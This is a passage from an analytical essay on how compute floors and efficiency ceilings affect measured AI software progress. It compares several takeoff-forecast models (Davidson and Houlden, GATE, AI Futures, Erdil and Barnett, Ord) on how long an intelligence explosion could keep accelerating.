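Moving the assumed floor from 1 to 1.5 triples the measured progress. A 1% error in the floor changes the excess above it by 1% when the task is at twice its floor, by 10% at 1.1 times the floor, and by 100% at 1.01 times. The unit is therefore least reliable close to the floor, where it differs most from doublings.

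Using a proved lower bound as the floor gives the smallest number of times the excess over the true floor could have halved. The bound doesn't give a largest number, because the newest method might be exactly at the true floor and so have removed all the remaining excess.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much a wrong floor can distort measured progress. Between June and September 2026, the record fell from 77.34 seconds to 76. The excess over 75 seconds, the floor that the records suggested at the time, fell by 57%, while the excess over a 6-second floor fell by 2%. By the end of October the record was 6.7 seconds, so an analyst still using the 75-second floor would have had a negative excess, which has no logarithm.

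Even with a published hardware limit, people can disagree about how much progress was made. The two attention kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip reached 71% and 79% of its official peak speed. Measured against that peak, the newer kernel removed about a third of the older kernel's excess time. If the newer kernel can become only 3.7% faster, as one test suggested, it removed three quarters of the excess.

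### What an AI workforce gains

Even if the floor were known exactly, halvings of the excess compute above it would be the wrong unit for predicting acceleration. Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, each using twice the minimum compute. Halving the excess four times raises their number to 1,333, then 1,600, 1,778 and 1,882. The first halving adds 333 researchers and the fourth about 105, and the total can never exceed 2,000. The feedback loop therefore weakens even if researchers produce as many ideas as before.

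The inverse of the excess could even make progress look explosive when it isn't. If the excess above a floor of 1 unit falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 units, its inverse grows 100-fold, but the chips can run only 1% more AI researchers. Ord describes a similar case with reliability. As the share of tasks that an AI system gets right approaches 100%, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, even though the system has improved by only a finite amount.

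The right unit depends on the question. The excess above the floor is better for judging whether researchers are running out of ideas, if analysts know the floor well enough. Efficiency is better for predicting whether AI research will accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and by that measure the slowdown is real.

A measuring error becomes harder to separate from a real decline once AI does the research, because a smaller gain in efficiency also slows the search for later ideas. In the search model, steady improvement requires the total number of designs tried to keep growing at a constant percentage rate. Human researchers can sustain that growth if laboratories keep hiring, but AI researchers on a fixed number of chips can do so only while efficiency gains keep increasing their number, which stops near the floor.

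Suppose k is 1 and AI researchers do all the searching for ways to reduce the compute they run on. Far from the floor, each halving of the excess nearly doubles the number of researchers, which is just enough to complete the next halving in the same time. If a halving takes one year at 1,000 times the floor, it takes about 2.4 years at twice the floor and 15 years at 1.1 times. Improvements become rarer in the same proportion, so a slowdown that began as an effect of the unit becomes a real decline in the number of ideas.

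This applies to making AI researchers of a given ability cheaper to run. Better software can also make them more able, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh the two kinds of progress. They note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A laboratory could therefore be close to the floor for today's AI researchers and still speed up its research by building better ones. Neither runtime efficiency nor the excess would capture that gain.

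Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which measures how much a more capable AI system raises research productivity. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more human staff or compute only if productivity rose by at least 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9% per point, though they see signs that it has been rising. The test doesn't require knowing the floor, but a result above 15% wouldn't show how long the acceleration could last.

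## What takeoff forecasts assume about limits

Takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research. They have to assume how far software is from its limits and how early those limits start to slow research, because how long progress could keep accelerating depends on both. Forecasters argue mostly about the distance, but when the slowdown starts can matter just as much.

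### A ceiling that lowers r with every doubling

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper compares AI with the brain to estimate the distance to the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and it also models progress towards that limit. The simulation starts when AI takes over all research at one company, and the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then depends on AI labour, compute for experiments and how hard improvements have become to find.

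If AI labour doubles, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^p. The exponent p is λ multiplied by labour's share of the credit for research progress, with the rest going to experiments. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ and a half for the share, so p is 0.3, and twice as much AI labour makes progress 23% faster. Their r is p/β, the returns to extra AI labour when compute for experiments doesn't grow. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

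next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. With r at 0.6, it takes 15% longer.

If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in finite time. To prevent this, the model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 OOMs (about 33 doublings) away, an r that starts at 1.2 falls by 0.036 with each doubling. It drops below 1 after the sixth doubling and reaches 0.6 after 5 OOMs. Because p stays fixed, a falling r means a rising β, so improvements get harder to find at an increasing rate. Davidson and Houlden argue that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and that software may come to resemble those fields.

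The same assumption also lowers the starting value of r. After their other adjustments, Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is 1.7 for present software. They assume software is about 10 OOMs from its limits, so r falls by 0.17 per OOM. They then allow for 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which reduces r by 0.5, to 1.2.

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If software is 10 OOMs from its limits and gains 3, only 7 should remain, but the median simulation starts with 11. If 11 remain after a gain of 3, software is 14 OOMs from its limits today, r falls by only 0.12 per OOM, and the simulation should start with r at about 1.34. Acceleration would then last for 2.8 OOMs instead of 1.8.

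### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. They drew the distance uniformly from its range and the other three inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2× | 8× | 32× |
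| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The results are expressed in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which reflects gains in both compute and software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone must make six years of its usual progress to produce three years of AI progress.

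| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, which makes the one-year results about 60% and 20%.

Those one-year results could have come from the initial speed-up alone. If software progressed six times as fast as before for a year, without accelerating, it would produce three years of AI progress, and at twenty times as fast it would produce ten. Under the inputs in the first table, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least twentyfold. Progress accelerates in some simulations and slows down in others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel.

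Acceleration matters more over four months. At a steady pace, three years of progress in that time would require an initial speed-up of at least 18. The chance of that is 21%, about half the 41% chance of three years' progress in the simulations. Ten years of progress in four months would require a steady speed-up of 60, far above the top of the range for the initial speed-up, so progress must have accelerated in every simulation that reached ten years.

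The distance to the ceiling mainly affects the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year. The model counts each OOM as one year of progress, so ten years of progress is impossible in the 40% of simulations where the ceiling is less than ten OOMs away. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, r starts at a median of 1.7 and the ceiling is 14 OOMs away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, while the chance of three years barely changes, at 59%.

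### The same distance with a different shape

Davidson and Houlden write that their rule for r "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall sooner if large gains require experiments too big for the available chips, or they might stay near their present level until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits.

The second possibility is close to what happens if the growth rate is simply multiplied by 1 − f, where f is efficiency as a share of its ceiling. It is easy to calculate how long acceleration would last in each case. Under the falling-r rule, after x OOMs of progress towards a ceiling D OOMs away,

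r = r_0 · (1 − x/D)

where r_0 is the starting value. Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens at x = D(1 − 1/r_0). If D is 10, that is 1.7 OOMs for a starting r of 1.2, and 5.8 OOMs for a starting r of 2.4.

With the other rule, the growth rate is proportional to A^(p − β) · (1 − f). When efficiency rises by 1%, the first factor rises by p − β percent, which equals p(1 − 1/r), and the second falls by f/(1 − f) percent. Acceleration ends when the two are equal:

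f/(1 − f) = p(1 − 1/r)

If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, the right-hand side is 0.05 and f is about 0.048, which is 1.3 OOMs below the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates for the first 8.7 of the 10 OOMs. If r is 2.4 instead, the right-hand side is 0.175, f is 0.15, and progress accelerates for the first 9.2 OOMs.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, uses a third rule. It multiplies software's growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in OOMs. If the ceiling starts 10 OOMs away, then after 5 OOMs of progress software grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling. Under the 1 − f rule, growth at that point would be a thousandth of a percent slower than without a ceiling.

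The table applies all three rules to Davidson and Houlden's equation, with p at 0.3 and the ceiling 10 OOMs away. The last column uses their median starting pace. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days.

| Rule | r at the start | OOMs before progress starts to slow | Peak pace, compared with the start | Months to cover 8 OOMs |
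|---|---|---|---|---|
| r falls with each doubling | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1× | 40 |
| *GATE* | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.01× | 12 |
| Growth multiplied by 1 − f | 1.2 | 8.7 | 2.6× | 7 |
| r falls with each doubling | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.5× | 4 |
| *GATE* | 2.4 | 7.5 | 5.1× | 4 |
| Growth multiplied by 1 − f | 2.4 | 9.2 | 34× | 3 |

If r starts at 1.2, the choice of rule affects how long acceleration lasts more than the distance to the ceiling does. Under the falling-r rule, acceleration lasts for 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away and 2.7 OOMs if it is 16 OOMs away. Under the 1 − f rule, acceleration lasts for 1.7 OOMs even if the ceiling is only 3 OOMs away.

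The two rules that slow progress early give different results. With r starting at 1.2, growth peaks slightly sooner under *GATE*'s rule than under the falling-r rule, but software covers 8 OOMs in less than a third of the time. By then it is still improving at half its starting pace, compared with 2% of that pace under the falling-r rule. This is because *GATE*'s factor only scales down the current growth rate, while a lower r makes each doubling take longer than the one before, and these delays compound.

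When r starts at 2.4, all three rules give similar times, because the early doublings take most of the time and the ceiling affects them little. The peak pace still differs across the rules by a factor of more than seven.

In these figures, a doubling of efficiency counts as one doubling of Davidson and Houlden's measure of software. But Davidson and Houlden think a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Using their estimate would raise the 8.7 to 9.0 and the 9.2 to 9.4, and leave the 1.7 and 5.8 unchanged.

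There is little evidence about which rule is right. Progress in LED efficiency slowed earlier than the logistic formula predicts, while progress in silicon solar cells did not. But both technologies were already within an order of magnitude of their ceilings when their efficiency records began, so we can't use them to tell whether returns start to fall when a ceiling is still 10 orders of magnitude away.

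Progress on a single task with a compute floor follows the 1 − f rule if research removes a constant share of the compute above that floor. The whole software stack might slow more gradually, because its parts could reach their ceilings at different times. Suppose four parts improve at the same rate, their gains multiply, and they can improve by 1, 2, 3 and 4 OOMs. Total progress continues at full pace for the first 4 OOMs, then falls to 75% of that pace until the total reaches 7 OOMs, 50% until it reaches 9, and 25% for the last OOM. This pace is slower than the 1 − f rule for most of the last 6 OOMs, but faster than *GATE*'s rule throughout.

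### Other models of an intelligence explosion

If r stays above 1, efficiency follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord argues that real progress could follow such a curve closely until it nears an upper bound. If that bound is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, the curve would fit for only a short time but would still cover a very wide range of capability.

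The case with r at 2.4 shows how this could happen. Without a ceiling, software would cover its first 8 OOMs in about three months and become infinitely good less than four days later. Under the 1 − f rule, a ceiling 10 OOMs away changes little before those last few days. Ord suggests a slightly different way to add a ceiling, which squares the right-hand side of the equation for growth without one, divides the square by a large constant and subtracts the result from the original right-hand side. Acceleration then ends after 8.7 OOMs with r at 1.2 and 9.2 with r at 2.4, the same as under the 1 − f rule.

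He also lists several ceilings that software might reach before any limit on intelligence. For instance, training data may lack information about some subjects, or the AI that starts the process may have weaknesses it can't overcome. Any forecast needs to account for the distance to the nearest ceiling, which could be much shorter than the distance to the best possible software.

Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, but leave this out of their worked example, where progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. How a ceiling would change that result depends on the rule used to model it. With a ceiling 10 OOMs away and growth multiplied by 1 − f, the tenfold speed-up still happens on schedule, because it takes only 2.6 OOMs of progress. Under the falling-r rule, with the same ceiling and the same starting λ and β, the pace peaks at about four times its starting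 value and then declines. Progress becomes ten times as fast under this rule only if the ceiling is at least about 16 OOMs away, which is the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

In the AI Futures (2025) model, an intelligence explosion ends by levelling off at the limits of intelligence, but its course depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Progress can accelerate on its own if AI systems gain research taste faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out and reaching superintelligence takes more compute.

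For Eli, one of the forecasters, the model produces a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding. He raises this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because laboratories with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute for experiments.

### When experiments limit the pace

A shortage of compute for experiments limits how fast software can improve. More chips would ease the shortage, but they wouldn't raise a ceiling on how efficient software can become.

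Erdil and Barnett make the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs experimental data, which extra effort can't fully replace. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, where anything below 1 means that each input limits what the other can achieve. Erdil and Barnett say that a value this low in AI research would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

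Erdil and Barnett also offer some indirect evidence. Among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress. Programming tools have automated much of the work in research without causing a dramatic acceleration. Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is weak and that AI research could be unusual.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He puts the objection into a standard economic formula:

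pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. K, L and the pace of research all equal 1 at the start. If ρ is negative and only labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|). The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits research to about six times its starting pace however many AI researchers there are.

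Davidson says he isn't sure how Erdil and Barnett got from there to less than a tenfold improvement, but Davidson and Houlden's inputs give a similar answer. Suppose K and labour, L, both equal 1 when AI takes over the research, and L then grows as A^0.6, where A is efficiency and the exponent allows for duplicated work. A 1% rise in efficiency increases the pace by 0.6% multiplied by labour's share, which is L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ). It also lowers the pace by β percent because further improvements are harder to find. Labour's share starts at a half and shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. With ρ at −0.4 and β at 0.25, r starts at 1.2, and the two effects balance once efficiency has risen about fourfold.

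| ρ | Highest possible pace | Acceleration ends, r = 1.2 at the start | Acceleration ends, r = 2.4 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6× | 0.6 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| −0.2 | 32× | 1.2 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 2.4 OOMs | 9.7 OOMs |
| 0 | No limit | Never | Never |

None of these cases includes a ceiling on efficiency. Rapid growth can end while most of the software stack still has room to improve, so an analyst who saw acceleration fade after an order of magnitude or two could easily mistake a shortage of experiments for a nearby ceiling.

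If the two inputs carry equal weight today, before AI takes over, the shortage matters even sooner. Davidson and Houlden's first automated researchers multiply research labour by 900. With ρ at −0.2 and the same β of 0.25, progress would slow from the first doubling after that jump. The jump itself would also help less. One of their calculations assumes that ρ is 0 and gives an initial speed-up of 15-fold. Changing ρ to −0.2 reduces the speed-up to 7.5-fold, and changing it to −0.4 reduces it to 4.3-fold. At a steady 4.3 times the old pace, software would deliver only about two years of AI progress in a year.

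Davidson argues that ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. The estimates also cover the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

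Davidson also thinks the pace limits implied by economic estimates are too low. He considers any limit below 10 times implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. These conversations are weaker evidence than they may seem, because sceptics doubt the researchers' judgements on this question. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

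By Davidson's rough ranking, his most important argument is that AI can improve by several routes, and a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion only if it held back all of them. For example, giving an existing model better tools and instructions might improve its abilities a lot without large experiments.

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson replies that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

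Chan and colleagues are less sure, because experiments may have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, better software doesn't solve the problem, since it makes the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor. The limited data available then suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible. But nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to larger ones, and might learn to do it better.

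Davidson's argument about experiments also depends on efficiency having room to grow. An experiment that trains a small model to a given level requires some minimum amount of compute, and once researchers get near that minimum, they can't run many more experiments on the same chips. This could slow research on large models, even if those models are still far from their own limits.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion early on but might stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. This is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's view that an explosion is unlikely, and they disagree more about how far one would go than about whether it would happen.

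### The shortest possible improvement cycle

Even with unlimited labour and experiments, AI systems need time to build their successors. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, and their gains add up without limit. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however much each cycle achieves.

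He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next three take a year, six months and three months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. After four years the computers have doubled in speed five times and are 32 times as fast. From then on their speed rises 16-fold every year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

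Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential pace that human researchers can manage, then accelerate as AI shortens the research cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential, leveling off only as efficiency nears its ceiling. Forecasters therefore couldn't tell from the end of acceleration how close the ceiling was. If they mistook it for the start of the final slowdown, they could fail to predict many further orders of magnitude of growth.

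Some cycles take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools it works with. Ord expects such cycles to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model changes too. Training a new model takes much longer, and Chan and colleagues say the largest runs can last three months or more. At Davidson and Houlden's median starting pace, software would double about eight times during a three-month run, so the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Laboratories could avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training.

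Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which laboratories use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long. If five doublings of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, it takes six in this version. The results hardly change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years of progress in the same time.

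But this version has no minimum training time, and a floor on training compute would create one. With a fixed stock of chips, the shortest possible run is the minimum training compute divided by the chips' operations per second. At 10^21 operations per second, a run of 10^28 operations takes about four months. If better software cut the run to 10^25 operations, it would take less than three hours. But if a system of the required ability needed at least 10^27 operations, no run could be shorter than about 12 days, and once training reached that floor, greater efficiency could not shorten the cycle.
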